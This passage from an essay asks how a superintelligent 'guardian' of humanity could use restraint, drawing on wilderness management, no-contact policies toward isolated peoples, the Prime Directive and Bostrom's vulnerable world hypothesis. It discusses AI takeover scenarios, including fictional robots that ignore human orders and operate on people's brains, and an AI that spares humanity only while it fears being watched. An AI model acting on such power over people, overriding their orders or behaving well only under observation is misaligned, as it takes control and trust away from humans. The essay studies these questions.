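6. Judge how each part would affect five qualities of the area: whether it is untrammeled, undeveloped and natural, whether it offers solitude or primitive recreation, and whether it keeps any other features of value, such as historic sites.

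The form in Wilderness Connect's *Minimum Requirements Analysis Framework Workbook* (2024) has two stopping points, each with the word "STOP" and an instruction to take no action.

Any manipulation of nature counts against the untrammeled quality, even if it removes a foreign weed and saves a native plant. Managers can improve that score only by ending an existing manipulation. The damage counts as worse if the action is untested, needs repeating, or shapes the result instead of just removing something people caused.

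### The same procedure for a guardian

The table adapts the procedure to the engineered pandemic among the test cases.

| Wilderness manager | Guardian |
|---|---|
| Describes the problem without a solution | Writes "a group may release a virus", not "raid the laboratory" |
| Asks whether anyone could solve it from outside | Asks whether a warning to the police would be enough |
| Looks for a listed reason to act | Checks whether the expected harm exceeds the catastrophe threshold |
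| Divides the job into parts | Destroys the virus but leaves arrests and trials to people |
| Considers doing nothing | Publishes a forecast of what would happen if it did nothing |
| Judges the effect on each quality | Counts the intervention as a cost to self-government, even if it works |

The asteroid would be an easy case, because the guardian could deal with it entirely from outside.

The rule in the last row, that managers must consider the cumulative effect of their actions, may be the most valuable. Under it, a hundred successful interventions would count as a hundred intrusions. A guardian with this rule could not justify trillions of small, helpful corrections by pointing out that each was harmless.

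But the procedure has no formula for weighing one quality against another, so a manager who wants to act can often point to some quality under threat. Managers also fill in the form themselves, so the form restrains them mainly because other people can read it and sue. A guardian could publish its analysis too, but nobody could force it to stop intervening.

### Isle Royale

Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior about 45 miles long, has been legally protected wilderness since 1976. Wolves crossed an ice bridge from the mainland around 1949 and lived mostly on moose. According to the National Park Service's *Record of Decision* (2018), there were 50 wolves in 1980 but only two by 2017. The two were closely related and could not have healthy young. Meanwhile, moose were increasing by about 22 per cent a year and eating the young fir trees.

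People had helped cause the decline. Mihell reports that around 1980 a visitor broke the rules by bringing a dog, which gave the wolves a virus that contributed to 36 deaths. Ice bridges also became less reliable as the climate warmed, so new wolves were less likely to arrive.

The Park Service considered four plans:

- do nothing
- wait for better evidence that the island needed wolves
- bring in 6 to 15 wolves, then more whenever necessary for at least 20 years
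- bring in 20 to 30 wolves within three years, and none at all after five

It chose the last plan because it wanted to act soon but not repeatedly. A guardian told to intervene as little as possible would face the same choice. If it always took the smallest step that would work for now, it might have to intervene so often that it interfered more in total than it would have with one large step.

Mihell reports that Marvin Roberson, a forest ecologist at the Sierra Club, feared a "cycle of manipulation" and would have let the wolves die out, as large predators often do on islands. Kevin Proescholdt of the campaign group Wilderness Watch argued that the island would stop being wild as soon as the wolves landed. But most of the hundreds of people who wrote to the park's superintendent, Phyllis Green, wanted wolves on the island.

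Green said the decision was meant to keep all the parts of the island as they were. That goal is close to the starting-state baseline for an AI and depends just as much on the starting date. Caribou and lynx had lived on the island for thousands of years before hunters and trappers wiped them out, while the moose and wolves had both arrived within the past century or so.

The Park Service moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports 37 wolves and 524 moose, down from about 2,000 moose in 2019. For the first time in 68 years, researchers saw no calves in their winter count. The young firs have not recovered either. They grew 2.7 centimetres in a year, but typically grow about 20 when few moose are eating them. An ice bridge formed for about two weeks in early 2026, so wolves might still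 have arrived by themselves, though probably too late for the last pair.

People gave up their commitment to leave Isle Royale alone because conditions changed, although their fondness for wolves made this easier. The wolves are now doing well, but anyone who wants to keep the island as it was in 2019 may soon have to decide whether to rescue the moose.

### Oostvaardersplassen

The Oostvaardersplassen is a fenced nature reserve near Amsterdam, on land that Dutch engineers reclaimed from water in the 1960s. In the 1980s and 1990s, managers brought in cattle, horses and red deer to keep the grass short for geese. ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare*, the report of an international committee, describes the policy that followed as "minimal intervention". The reserve had no wolves to control the herds, and the animals could not leave when food ran out.

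In December 2017 the reserve had about 5,230 of these animals. By the end of April, 3,226 of them (62 per cent) had died, according to *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen* (Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers, 2018). Rangers had shot 89 per cent of the dead animals, nearly all because they were in poor condition. The policy was therefore less hands-off than it sounded, since rangers let the herds outgrow their food and then shot the animals that seemed too weak to survive the winter.

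Cornelissen and colleagues found that the winter of the Oostvaardersplassen cull was slightly warmer than average overall, with a cold spell in February and March. Earlier mild winters had allowed the herds to grow so large that a few weeks of frost were disastrous. DutchNews.nl's *Rangers culled nearly 3,000 animals in Oostvaardersplassen this winter* (2018) instead describes the winter as unusually long and wet.

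Many people were outraged. Protesters tried to break into the reserve with food. *Is the Netherlands too small for wilderness?* (Osterath, 2018) describes an elderly couple who fed the animals illegally twice a day. The authorities gave in and put out 600 tonnes of hay between March and early May. In April an official inquiry recommended reducing the herds to about 1,100 animals.

Ending the hands-off policy led to more shooting. DutchNews.nl's *Over half the Oostvaardersplassen deer now shot, 900 to go* (2019) reports a plan to kill about 1,830 deer to keep the herd small, whereas animals had previously been shot because they were starving.

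The dispute continues. Provincie Flevoland's *Ontheffing Wet natuurbescherming voor het doden van edelherten in de Oostvaardersplassen* (2026) explains that in February 2026 a court annulled the previous shooting permit because the province had not shown that a herd of 500 red deer would be genetically diverse enough. After further research, the province issued this new permit, which keeps the target of 500 and lasts until the start of 2029.

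The permit also gives an ecological argument against the old policy. Unregulated grazing had turned reeds and bushes into bare grassland, and 19 threatened species of breeding birds had disappeared. Plants and birds have begun to recover since the herds shrank. But visible suffering and public anger ended the policy before most of the evidence of recovery existed.

Provincie Flevoland's *Voortgangsrapportage OVP*, a progress report on the Oostvaardersplassen reserve, calls it a "made" area that resulted from what people did and failed to do. People had chosen the species and built the fence, so they could hardly blame nature alone when animals starved there. A guardian that confined humans to Earth would also share responsibility for any famine they could have escaped by leaving.

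### Yellowstone

Managers of Yellowstone National Park fought fires for most of its history. In 1972 they began to let some lightning fires burn, because fire helps renew the park's forests. Yellowstone is not legally designated wilderness, so this was the Park Service's own policy. By the end of 1987, managers had let 235 fires burn. These burned only about 140 square kilometres in total, and all went out naturally.

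The summer of 1988 was the driest in the park's recorded history. On 21 July, when fires covered roughly 70 square kilometres, managers decided to fight them all. They could not stop the largest, which kept spreading until rain and snow arrived in September. Fires affected about 3,200 square kilometres that year, or 36 per cent of the park. This was more than 20 times the area the policy had allowed to burn in the previous 16 years.

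Managers had learned very little in those 16 years about how the policy would work in an extreme drought. A guardian's record could mislead people in the same way, because a rule may work for 50 ordinary years without being tested in the kind of crisis it exists for.

Dry weather and outside pressure together broke the commitment to leave the wilderness alone. Fires threatened nearby towns, and many journalists and politicians blamed the policy for the whole disaster, even though the largest fire started outside the park from a woodcutter's cigarette and crews fought it from the beginning. A guardian known for holding back would probably also be blamed for disasters it had tried to stop.

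The policy came back, however. A government review supported letting some natural fires burn within clearer limits, and Yellowstone adopted a stricter plan in 1992. The forest also grew back over much of the burned land without replanting. People may be more willing to restore a policy of restraint if the damage from its worst failure is less permanent than it looked. A guardian whose failure killed millions of people would not benefit from this, because the deaths would be permanent.

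### Untouched or natural?

The Wilderness Act requires managers to leave an area untrammeled and to preserve its natural conditions. These aims can conflict. In an example from Wilderness Connect, a foreign weed has spread across more than 80 per cent of a wilderness in seven years, and a native plant that an endangered butterfly depends on is dying out. Managers can remove the weed, which makes the area more natural but less untrammeled, or leave it and risk losing the butterfly.

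Climate change causes this conflict almost everywhere, because park boundaries cannot keep out warmer air. Managers who do nothing let other people's emissions reshape the area. If they plant new trees, water the old ones and move animals to cooler places, they are tending it like a garden, and they may never be able to stop. It is also unclear what "natural" means once the conditions that shaped the original forest no longer exist nearby.

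The Park Service now distinguishes between resisting, accepting and directing change. On Isle Royale, managers resisted change by bringing in wolves. They could have accepted it by letting the island's wolves die out, or directed it by trying to build a different community of animals, perhaps with caribou and lynx, as Roberson suggested.

A guardian could face a similar choice even if it had never interfered with human society. Suppose AIs outside a reserve invented cheap machines that did every job better than people, and traders brought them in. The guardian could keep the machines out to preserve the old way of life, or leave people free to buy them and let that way of life disappear. More than 60 years after the Wilderness Act, wilderness managers still settle such conflicts case by case, and a more intelligent manager would still have to choose between preserving something and leaving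 it alone.

### Did people invent wilderness?

In his 1995 essay *The Trouble with Wilderness*, the historian William Cronon argued that wilderness is a human creation. Europeans once used the word for frightening or useless land. Romantic writers and Americans nostalgic for the frontier later made such land sacred. The US government made some of its wilderness look empty by removing the people who lived there. The Blackfeet gave up land that became part of Glacier National Park on the condition that they could still hunt there, but officials later accused them of poaching. Cronon also feared that people who revered distant wilderness would neglect the nature around their homes.

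Critics replied that Cronon had confused an idea with real places. The historian Samuel Hays thought the essay overlooked the people who had campaigned to protect particular forests and valleys. The biologist Donald Waller argued that large wild areas support species and natural processes that cannot survive in gardens or on farms, whatever anyone believes about wilderness.

The Act does not require untouched land either. An area qualifies if it "generally appears to have been affected primarily by the forces of nature". *The Wilderness Act's Wilderness Definition* quotes John Saylor, one of the Act's sponsors, who explained that the sentence about untrammeled land states an ideal and the next sentence describes actual areas.

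These replies are good reasons to protect wild land, which Cronon also wanted to do. But they don't answer his point that somebody has to choose what belongs there. The founders of a human reserve would likewise have to choose what counts as "unmodified" human life. People already have vaccines, spectacles and pacemakers, and some have electrodes in their brains. Wherever the founders drew the line, some people's ordinary way of life might become an offence, as hunting did for the Blackfeet.

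### Wild animal suffering

Some philosophers, of whom Oscar Horta is one of the best known, object to leaving nature alone because so many animals suffer in it. They argue that suffering is bad whoever experiences it. Most animals have far more young than can survive. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the young survive to replace their parents. The other 1,998 die early, often by starving or being eaten. These philosophers conclude that people should prevent much of this suffering if they can do so without causing something worse.

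Mill made a related argument in his essay *Nature*. He observed that nature does to people every day nearly everything that they hang or imprison one another for doing, and he concluded that we should not treat nature as a moral guide.

Two objections to helping wild animals are that nobody knows how much a tadpole feels, if it feels anything, and that people would probably make things worse. If they removed predators to protect deer, the herd might grow until it starved, as herds did at the Oostvaardersplassen. This risk is a strong reason for humans to be careful, but a superintelligence might predict the results well enough to help.

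Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give a different objection in *Zoopolis* (2011). They regard communities of wild animals as sovereign, somewhat like nations, so outsiders should not run them but may help in ways that leave them able to manage their own affairs. This arrangement closely resembles a protectorate, although wild animals cannot agree to it.

A guardian that preserved Earth's existing life would also preserve the suffering of wild animals, perhaps for millions of years. Parks on lifeless planets would avoid the problem. If the guardian instead reduced animal suffering wherever it could, people might ask why it ignored human suffering that was just as severe. It could reply that people have a right to run their own lives, which is a much better reason for letting an adult take risks than for letting a fawn starve.

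### How people differ from wolves and deer

Wolves could not tell the Park Service whether they wanted other wolves to join them, and people who claimed to speak for the animals at the Oostvaardersplassen disagreed about whether to feed or shoot them. Humans can object to a guardian's plans, ask for help and say what kind they want, so a guardian has less excuse for guessing. But it may also find it harder to hold back. Dutch officials gave in to pressure over hungry horses within one winter, and a guardian that cared about people would hear far more detailed appeals from starving parents.

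The deer did not know that rangers were watching them, but people who knew about a guardian might take more risks because they expected it to rescue them. To keep to a policy of restraint, the guardian would have to hold back even when people faced dangers they had accepted only for that reason.

The purpose of restraint differs too. Congress protected wilderness for "the use and enjoyment of the American people". A human reserve on the same terms would exist for the enjoyment of AIs, and readers had much the same worry about Schwitzgebel's nature-loving AI. Respect for people's choices would be a better reason to leave them alone.

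Finally, the managers in all three cases answered to other humans. Letters encouraged the Park Service to bring in wolves, protests forced Dutch officials to put out hay, and a court later stopped them from shooting deer until they had better evidence. Most of this pressure came from people outside the reserves, who had votes, lawyers and newspapers. People under a guardian would have no powerful outsiders to appeal to. Without that pressure, a guardian might keep its promise of restraint much longer than the managers did, even when it ought to intervene.

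## What do no-contact rules between societies show, from isolated peoples to the Prime Directive?

Unlike the wolves of Isle Royale, isolated peoples can express whether they want contact, and many refuse it by shooting arrows at outsiders. Groups in ten countries avoid lasting contact, and several governments forbid anyone to approach them. These governments could easily overpower a few hundred hunters, but they leave them alone. Their policies are probably the closest real parallel to a superintelligence that guards humanity and otherwise leaves it alone. Some anthropologists think the policies are letting isolated peoples die out.

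### No contact in Brazil and India

Until the mid-1980s, Brazil's government sought out isolated peoples because it regarded contact as progress. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, quotes Sydney Possuelo, who organised an expedition to the Arara people in 1981. Possuelo took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, and was determined that nobody would die. He said, "And the contact came, the diseases arrived, the Indians died." In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a specific policy of no contact.

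FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, carries out the policy. Its staff look for footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and traps, and they study aerial and satellite images. Once they find evidence that a group may be present, FUNAI can issue a land protection order, which closes the area to everyone except official monitors. Staff at protection posts, often on rivers leading into the forest, try to keep out loggers, miners and missionaries. In 1998 Brazil fully recognised the Massaco territory for people no outsider had yet seen.

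A land protection order is a stopgap until the government marks out the territory permanently, which can take decades. FUNAI confirmed in 1999 that an isolated group, the Kawahiva, was living around the Rio Pardo in western Brazil. In 2005 a judge lobbied by loggers and local politicians overturned the order protecting them. Campaigners got the order reinstated, but twenty years later FUNAI was still promising to finish marking out the land.

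The no-contact rule binds only outsiders, so isolated people may make contact whenever they like. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) describes several groups in Peru and Brazil that had done so. These contacts put pressure on officials to rethink the policy. One group, the Txapanawa, numbered about 40 and approached Brazilian officials on the Envira River in 2014.

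A 1956 Indian regulation bars outsiders from North Sentinel, an island about the size of Manhattan in the Bay of Bengal, unless they have official permission. But from the 1960s to the late 1990s, Indian officials kept trying to make contact, bringing coconuts and other gifts. In 1974 one party left a doll and a pig on the shore. The islanders speared both and shot a film-maker in the thigh. India eventually adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off", under which it watches the island from a distance.

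Two events have tested India's restraint toward the people of North Sentinel Island. Days after the 2004 tsunami, a coast guard helicopter flew over to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The crew saw no sign that the islanders had been harmed, so India never had to decide whether to feed starving people who were shooting at their rescuers. In 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. SAPIENS's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* reports that police could see his body on the beach but did not retrieve it.

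India is much less restrained on Great Nicobar, home to the isolated Shompen. The government plans to build a huge port, a city and a military base there, and 39 genocide scholars have warned that the project would destroy the Shompen. North Sentinel has nothing that the government wants so badly. A guardian would also find it easy to leave people alone where it gave up little by doing so, so a good record in such places would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

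### How many groups, and how many deaths?

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated groups, 124 of them in Brazil. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) gives 100 to 200 worldwide, but it also cites Survival International, so the two figures may not be independent. Associated Press' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) repeats Survival International's count. In 2016, Griffin reported an estimate of 50 to 100 groups in Brazil for the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

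The total also combines counts of groups with counts of peoples. Brazil counts every group separately, so its isolated Yanomami count as eight, while Peru's Mashco Piro count as one people although they live in several groups. Survival International's estimate in 2000 was only 70. The increase since then mostly reflects better evidence, and may not show whether isolated populations are growing.

Loggers threaten 64 per cent of these groups, miners 41 per cent, drug traffickers 32 per cent and missionaries 16 per cent. Survival International predicts that more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the invasions. This is a campaign group's forecast, but the threats it lists are specific and many are visible from the air.

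First contact has often been catastrophic. Out of curiosity, 69 members of Brazil's Cinta Larga people camped across the river from a new town in 1973, and 38 of them died of disease. Measles and tuberculosis killed three quarters of the Suruí Paiter between 1980 and 1986. India's Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised their islands in the 1850s, and about 50 are alive today.

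The summary of Survival International's report states that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The body of the report makes a narrower claim, that three quarters of the peoples who survived contact lost more than 80 per cent of their population. That figure comes from a 2014 study co-written by the anthropologist Robert Walker, whose conclusion about what governments should do is nearly the opposite of Survival International's.

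### The case for controlled contact

In June 2015 Walker and fellow anthropologist Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone. They thought loggers, miners and drug smugglers would reach every group sooner or later, so a planned meeting with doctors would be safer than an accidental one with criminals. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they wanted medical staff and translators to stay for at least a year, with enough food and reliable health monitoring.

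Their evidence on disease comes from Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*. They compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32. Death rates fell over time, both as the decades passed and as each society's first peaceful contact receded. The second trend fits

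y = 0.26 e^(−0.036x)

where y is the share of the population that an epidemic kills in a year and x is the number of years since contact. By this formula the death rate starts at 26 per cent and halves about every 19 years. A fuller model, which also includes the calendar year, gives 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one in 2015.

Even 10 per cent would mean 18 deaths in a village of 180. The prediction is also uncertain, because each trend alone explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics, and the records include just four epidemics since 2000. Hill's own experience is more encouraging. When missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay in 1978, one person died. In another Ache group of 35, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed, nobody died from contact.

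But when missionaries who had looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months went on leave, dozens of people died within weeks. Many people also died at an Ache community in 1975, when the missionaries took a holiday after a year of care, so the one-year minimum stay that Hill and Walker proposed would not have saved them. Walker and colleagues conclude that a contact team must be ready to stay for years or even decades. A guardian that started to treat the sick would take on a similar commitment, because people would soon rely on its help.

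The other half of the argument is that isolation is failing. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to measure the clearings that eight isolated groups had made for villages and gardens over 10 to 14 years. At roughly nine people per hectare, the largest group had about 400 members and was growing. The other seven each had fewer than 120 and showed no sizable growth. The study recommends the following policies:

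| | Population growing | Population not growing |
|---|---|---|
| **Government could organise contact well** | Leave alone and watch from a distance | Make contact |
| **Government could not organise contact well** | Leave alone and watch from a distance | Improve protection and the plan for contact |

This is a sensible way to set out the choice, but clearings are an imperfect measure of population. People who flee loggers may give up gardens and live by hunting. The Mashco Piro, the largest known isolated people with about 750 members, probably did this, and a survey of gardens would miss most of them. A small population that is not growing may also be stable. FUNAI replied that isolated populations had grown in several parts of the Amazon under its policy.

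### The case against

Eighteen experts signed FUNAI's open letter rejecting the proposal. "There is never absolute control in contact situations," they wrote, according to Griffin. They argued that contacted people would also lose their land and their right to determine their own lives. Indigenous organisations from several countries called the idea dangerous and illegal in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*.

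Hill and Walker recommend contacting isolated peoples only if a government can organise it well. The best objection seems to be in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, which doubts that governments would carry out such a plan honestly. Peru had a policy of leaving isolated peoples alone, yet it opened about a third of one of their reserves to gas extraction. A government that breaks a simple rule to stay out could hardly be trusted to manage contact. Forest Peoples Programme agrees with Hill and Walker that isolated peoples have little chance of surviving unless protection improves drastically, but it would train emergency medical teams nearby and let the isolated group initiate any contact.

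Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* adds that people used Hill's remark that "No groups want to live isolated forever" to justify Chau's landing on North Sentinel. Chau had no medical team and no plan to stay for years with one, so the landing was nothing like what Hill and Walker had proposed. The case shows how easily people can use a careful argument for an exception to excuse contact that doesn't meet its conditions.

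The two sides also disagree about what isolated people want. Walker and colleagues report that everyone they interviewed after contact said isolated groups stay isolated mostly because they fear death and slavery, and that they want steel tools and new ideas. But the researchers could interview only people who had survived contact, and other survivors disagree. Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, told Survival International that anyone still in the forest should stay there, because there was nothing for them outside.

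Much of the current argument against contacting isolated peoples is that contact spreads disease. A superintelligent guardian would weaken this and other practical objections, because it could bring every medicine, stay for centuries and keep the gas companies out. If its contact killed nobody, the argument would have to rest on self-determination alone, and the dispute would be over whether people may refuse help that would very probably save them.

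### What protection costs the protector

Leaving isolated peoples alone is hard work. At one time as many as 40,000 illegal gold miners occupied Yanomami land, and Brazil has had to use armed force to clear invaders from isolated peoples' forests. Officials at the protection posts risk their lives. In 2020 members of an isolated group shot and killed Rieli Franciscato with an arrow, after he had spent decades protecting such groups for FUNAI. The state also gives up timber, minerals and routes for roads, which is why Peru allows drilling and mining in its reserves when officials judge that the projects serve the national interest.

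Nearly all of this force falls on outsiders. A guardian of a reserve would be in a similar position, since it would have to keep other AIs away from Earth. But the guardian of a protectorate would have to use force on the people whose independence it was supposed to respect, because nuclear missiles and engineered viruses come from within their own society. Brazil's policy provides very little guidance on how to do that, because FUNAI does not stop wars between isolated groups.

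The protector must also act without asking the people it protects what they want. International law requires free, prior and informed consent for any project on Indigenous land. Nobody can get consent from people who refuse to talk, and trying to get it would be contact, so Survival International concludes that the law forbids all activity on their land. Officials have to infer people's wishes from arrows, snares and crossed spears on the paths, which are clear enough as a demand that intruders leave. But nobody knows whether the women and children of North Sentinel agree with the man who aimed at the helicopter, or what any of them would choose if they knew about vaccines.

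Informed consent would be difficult even for people who could talk to their guardian. Forest Peoples Programme calls it an illusion that, before first contact, isolated people could receive "full information" about an economy they have never seen. Humans deciding how much help to accept from a superintelligence might not understand the consequences any better, and they would have to get most of their information from the superintelligence.

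### The Prime Directive

Star Trek's Prime Directive is the best-known fictional rule of no contact. It forbids officers of Starfleet, a space fleet run by humans and their allies, from interfering with the natural development of other societies. In the 1968 episode "Bread and Circuses", the crew must not reveal who they are, interfere with the planet's social development or mention that other worlds exist. Later series apply the strictest version to societies that have not yet invented faster-than-light travel.

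Captains have found many exceptions:

- **The society has stopped developing.** In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), the episode that introduced the rule, a computer has kept a planet peaceful and obedient for 6,000 years. Captain Kirk decides that the rule protects only living, growing cultures, and talks the computer into destroying itself.
- **Somebody else interfered first.** In "A Private Little War" (1968), a rival empire gives guns to one side in a planet's conflict, so Kirk gives the same guns to the other side.
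- **Somebody asked for help.** In "Pen Pals" (1989), a girl on a planet that is breaking apart sends out a radio message. Captain Picard at first orders his crew to cut her off, then hears her voice and saves the planet.
- **The danger extends beyond one planet.** In "The Omega Directive" (1998), a substance could make fast space travel impossible across a vast region, and captains must destroy it even if they have to break the Prime Directive.

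The first exception is an awkward precedent for a guardian superintelligence, because Kirk uses it to free people from a machine much like that. The last exception is close to a rule of intervening only to prevent catastrophe.

In its strict form, the Prime Directive forbids rescuing a society even from extinction. In the Star Trek episode "Homeward" (1994), a planet is losing its atmosphere and its people don't know why. Captain Picard obeys the rule and prepares to watch them all die. An anthropologist secretly saves one village, but everyone else on the planet dies. He moves the villagers into a simulation of their home aboard the ship, then resettles them on another planet without telling them.

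The rule seems to protect nothing here, since a dead society has no natural development. A guardian that followed this directive would fail at its first task, because it would let the asteroid in the test cases strike. The rule was less strict in early Star Trek. In "The Paradise Syndrome" (1968), the crew try to deflect an asteroid from a planet whose people have no telescopes, and nobody on the ship suggests letting it hit.

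The best defence of a strict rule is in "Pen Pals". Picard's officers say they would save millions of people from an earthquake, and would also stop an epidemic. They become less sure when he asks about a war, and then about a government that enslaves its people. Each case resembles the one before, so an officer who accepts the first may end up overthrowing governments. This is a good reason to give an absolute rule to hundreds of captains who act alone, know little about the planets they visit and cannot easily consult anyone. The argument is weaker for a single well-informed guardian, which could keep to a published threshold for intervening.

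### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" has a prime directive with the opposite effect. Its robots, the humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." An inventor named Sledge built them after a terrible war, hoping they would prevent another. They do, but they also stop people from driving, using sharp tools and doing almost anything else that might hurt them.

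The humanoids take over a town without a fight. They offer a free trial, work better than any servant and ask people to sign over their property in return. People who remain unhappy get drugs or brain surgery, because the humanoids regard unhappiness as a harm too. Sledge tries to destroy the machine that controls the humanoids and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. The main character, Underhill, is left with nothing to do but sit with folded hands, and he insists that he is perfectly happy because he is afraid of the same operation.

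The two directives have different catastrophe thresholds. Under the strict Prime Directive the threshold is infinite, since no number of deaths justifies acting, while for the humanoids it is zero, so even the risk of slipping in the bath justifies acting. A threshold of two million expected deaths would avoid both results, but only if the guardian measured harm in deaths. If it could also count misery, it might decide that a billion slightly unhappy people were a catastrophe.

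The story also shows that a duty to obey gives little protection if a duty to prevent harm overrides it. Underhill can give the humanoids orders, but they ignore any order that would put him at risk, including an order to leave.

### The zoo hypothesis

Some astronomers have wondered whether humanity already lives under a rule of no contact. The galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have reached Earth long ago, yet nobody has found any sign of them. In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that they know about us and have set our region aside as a kind of zoo or wilderness area. In a perfect zoo the animals would never notice the keepers, so Ball predicted that we would never find them, which makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

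If it is true, the keepers did not intervene to stop the Black Death, the slave trade or two world wars. They might have deflected a few asteroids without telling us, like Tegmark's Protector God, but we have no evidence that they did.

The usual objection to a no-contact rule is that a single defector would ruin it. Every civilisation, and every faction within it, would have to obey the rule for millions of years. Yudkowsky's argument about many independent superintelligences also applies here, because with enough civilisations at least one would probably defect. Defenders reply that the first civilisation to arise might have imposed the rule on all later ones.

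The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan tested this reply in 2011. No influence can travel faster than light, so an older civilisation can shape a younger one from the start only if

t₂ − t₁ ≥ d / c

where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the two arise, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. Suppose they are 40,000 light years apart and the second arises 10,000 years after the first. It will develop for another 30,000 years before it can hear of any rule, and by then it may have contacted whomever it likes. Forgan simulated galaxies in which civilisations arose at different times and places, and found that the first one usually failed to reach all the others in time, even when there were few of them.

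In a 2017 paper, *The Galactic Club or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan asked whether civilisations could instead be linked through their neighbours. For most settings of the model, they formed several separate groups, each of which could have its own rules. A single galaxy-wide group formed only if civilisations were fairly numerous, lasted several million years and arose no more than a few million years apart.

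These results count against a no-contact rule that depends on everyone's agreement, but keepers who lived nearby would not need that agreement. They could turn back visitors at the edge of the solar system, as India turns back boats from North Sentinel. Radio messages would be harder to stop, because a civilization that broke the rule could send them from thousands of light years away.

A guardian on Earth would have a much easier job than Forgan's first civilisation, because a signal can reach the far side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. Every rival laboratory would be within its reach from the start. AIs that spread across the galaxy and left Earth as a reserve would face the full problem Forgan describes. If those 40,000 light years away changed their minds about the reserve, nobody on Earth would know for 40,000 years.

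### Appeals to future AIs

Few writers on AI alignment seem to have explicitly proposed a Prime Directive for AI. The closest thing is a small collection of open letters to AIs that do not exist yet, written in the hope that they will end up in AI training data. The letters appeal to a machine that nobody controls, so they give reasons instead of the rules a designer would write.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) collects about 40 arguments for sparing humanity and describes a "minimal benevolence" that an AI could adopt if it were unsure what true benevolence required. Such an AI would keep the current world but remove its worst features. It would prevent extinction and unbearable suffering, would not rewrite anyone's mind against their will, and would otherwise leave people free to do whatever they wanted.

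This sounds like a guardian's role, but Turchin's list also has the AI prevent human death and allows people only freedoms that do not conflict with the earlier items. An AI that took this literally would have to ban mountaineering, as the humanoids would. Turchin foresees such problems and says the items are hints, not strict rules.

Turchin suggests that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on people. If the AI controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that would be the output of 100,000 stars, far more than a reserve on Earth would need. In return, the AI would protect itself against several unlikely dangers. It might be in a simulation that tests how it treats humans, or it might one day meet aliens who judge it by its record. It could also kill people later if it found a reason to, but might be unable to bring them back.

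These arguments would give people little security. An AI that spares humanity to keep its options open could still decide to kill everyone later. An AI restrained by fear of a test would lose that restraint once it became confident that nobody was watching. Turchin likewise distinguishes sincere benevolence from benevolence that lasts only as long as somebody can enforce it. Turchin guesses that publishing the message improves humanity's chances by about 1 per cent, but has no evidence to check this against.

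Chakrabarti (2025) wrote a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity and the natural conditions that people need to survive, revising a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström and two others. One argument in it uses a version of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens may already be watching Earth. If they are, they evidently tolerate life here, but the AI cannot know how they would react if it destroyed that life or rebuilt the solar system. Chakrabarti also argues that an AI will probably create other AIs, and would be safer if they had learned from its example not to destroy their makers.

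Chakrabarti admits that writing to a superintelligence is probably quixotic. The letter's central request is also much smaller than a Prime Directive. An AI could fully meet it by keeping humanity alive and protecting the oceans and forests, even if it also ran every government on Earth.

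## How much watching and force would preventing catastrophe take?

Yudkowsky hoped his Sysop would be unobtrusive, and the case for a Gatekeeper is that people might seldom notice it. Both depend on the assumption that a guardian with a narrow task would intrude little on people's lives. That seems right for some dangers, such as asteroids. But if one person anywhere could kill billions, a guardian might have to watch everyone just to stop that person.

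### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the best-known argument about how much watching might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial and grey ones do some harm, but a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that draws it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

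He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

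Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. A guardian with this threshold would tolerate disasters up to 600 times as deadly as a guardian with a threshold of two million deaths would.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it.
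- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it. For example, two nuclear states might each be safe only if they struck first.
- **Type 2b:** A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.
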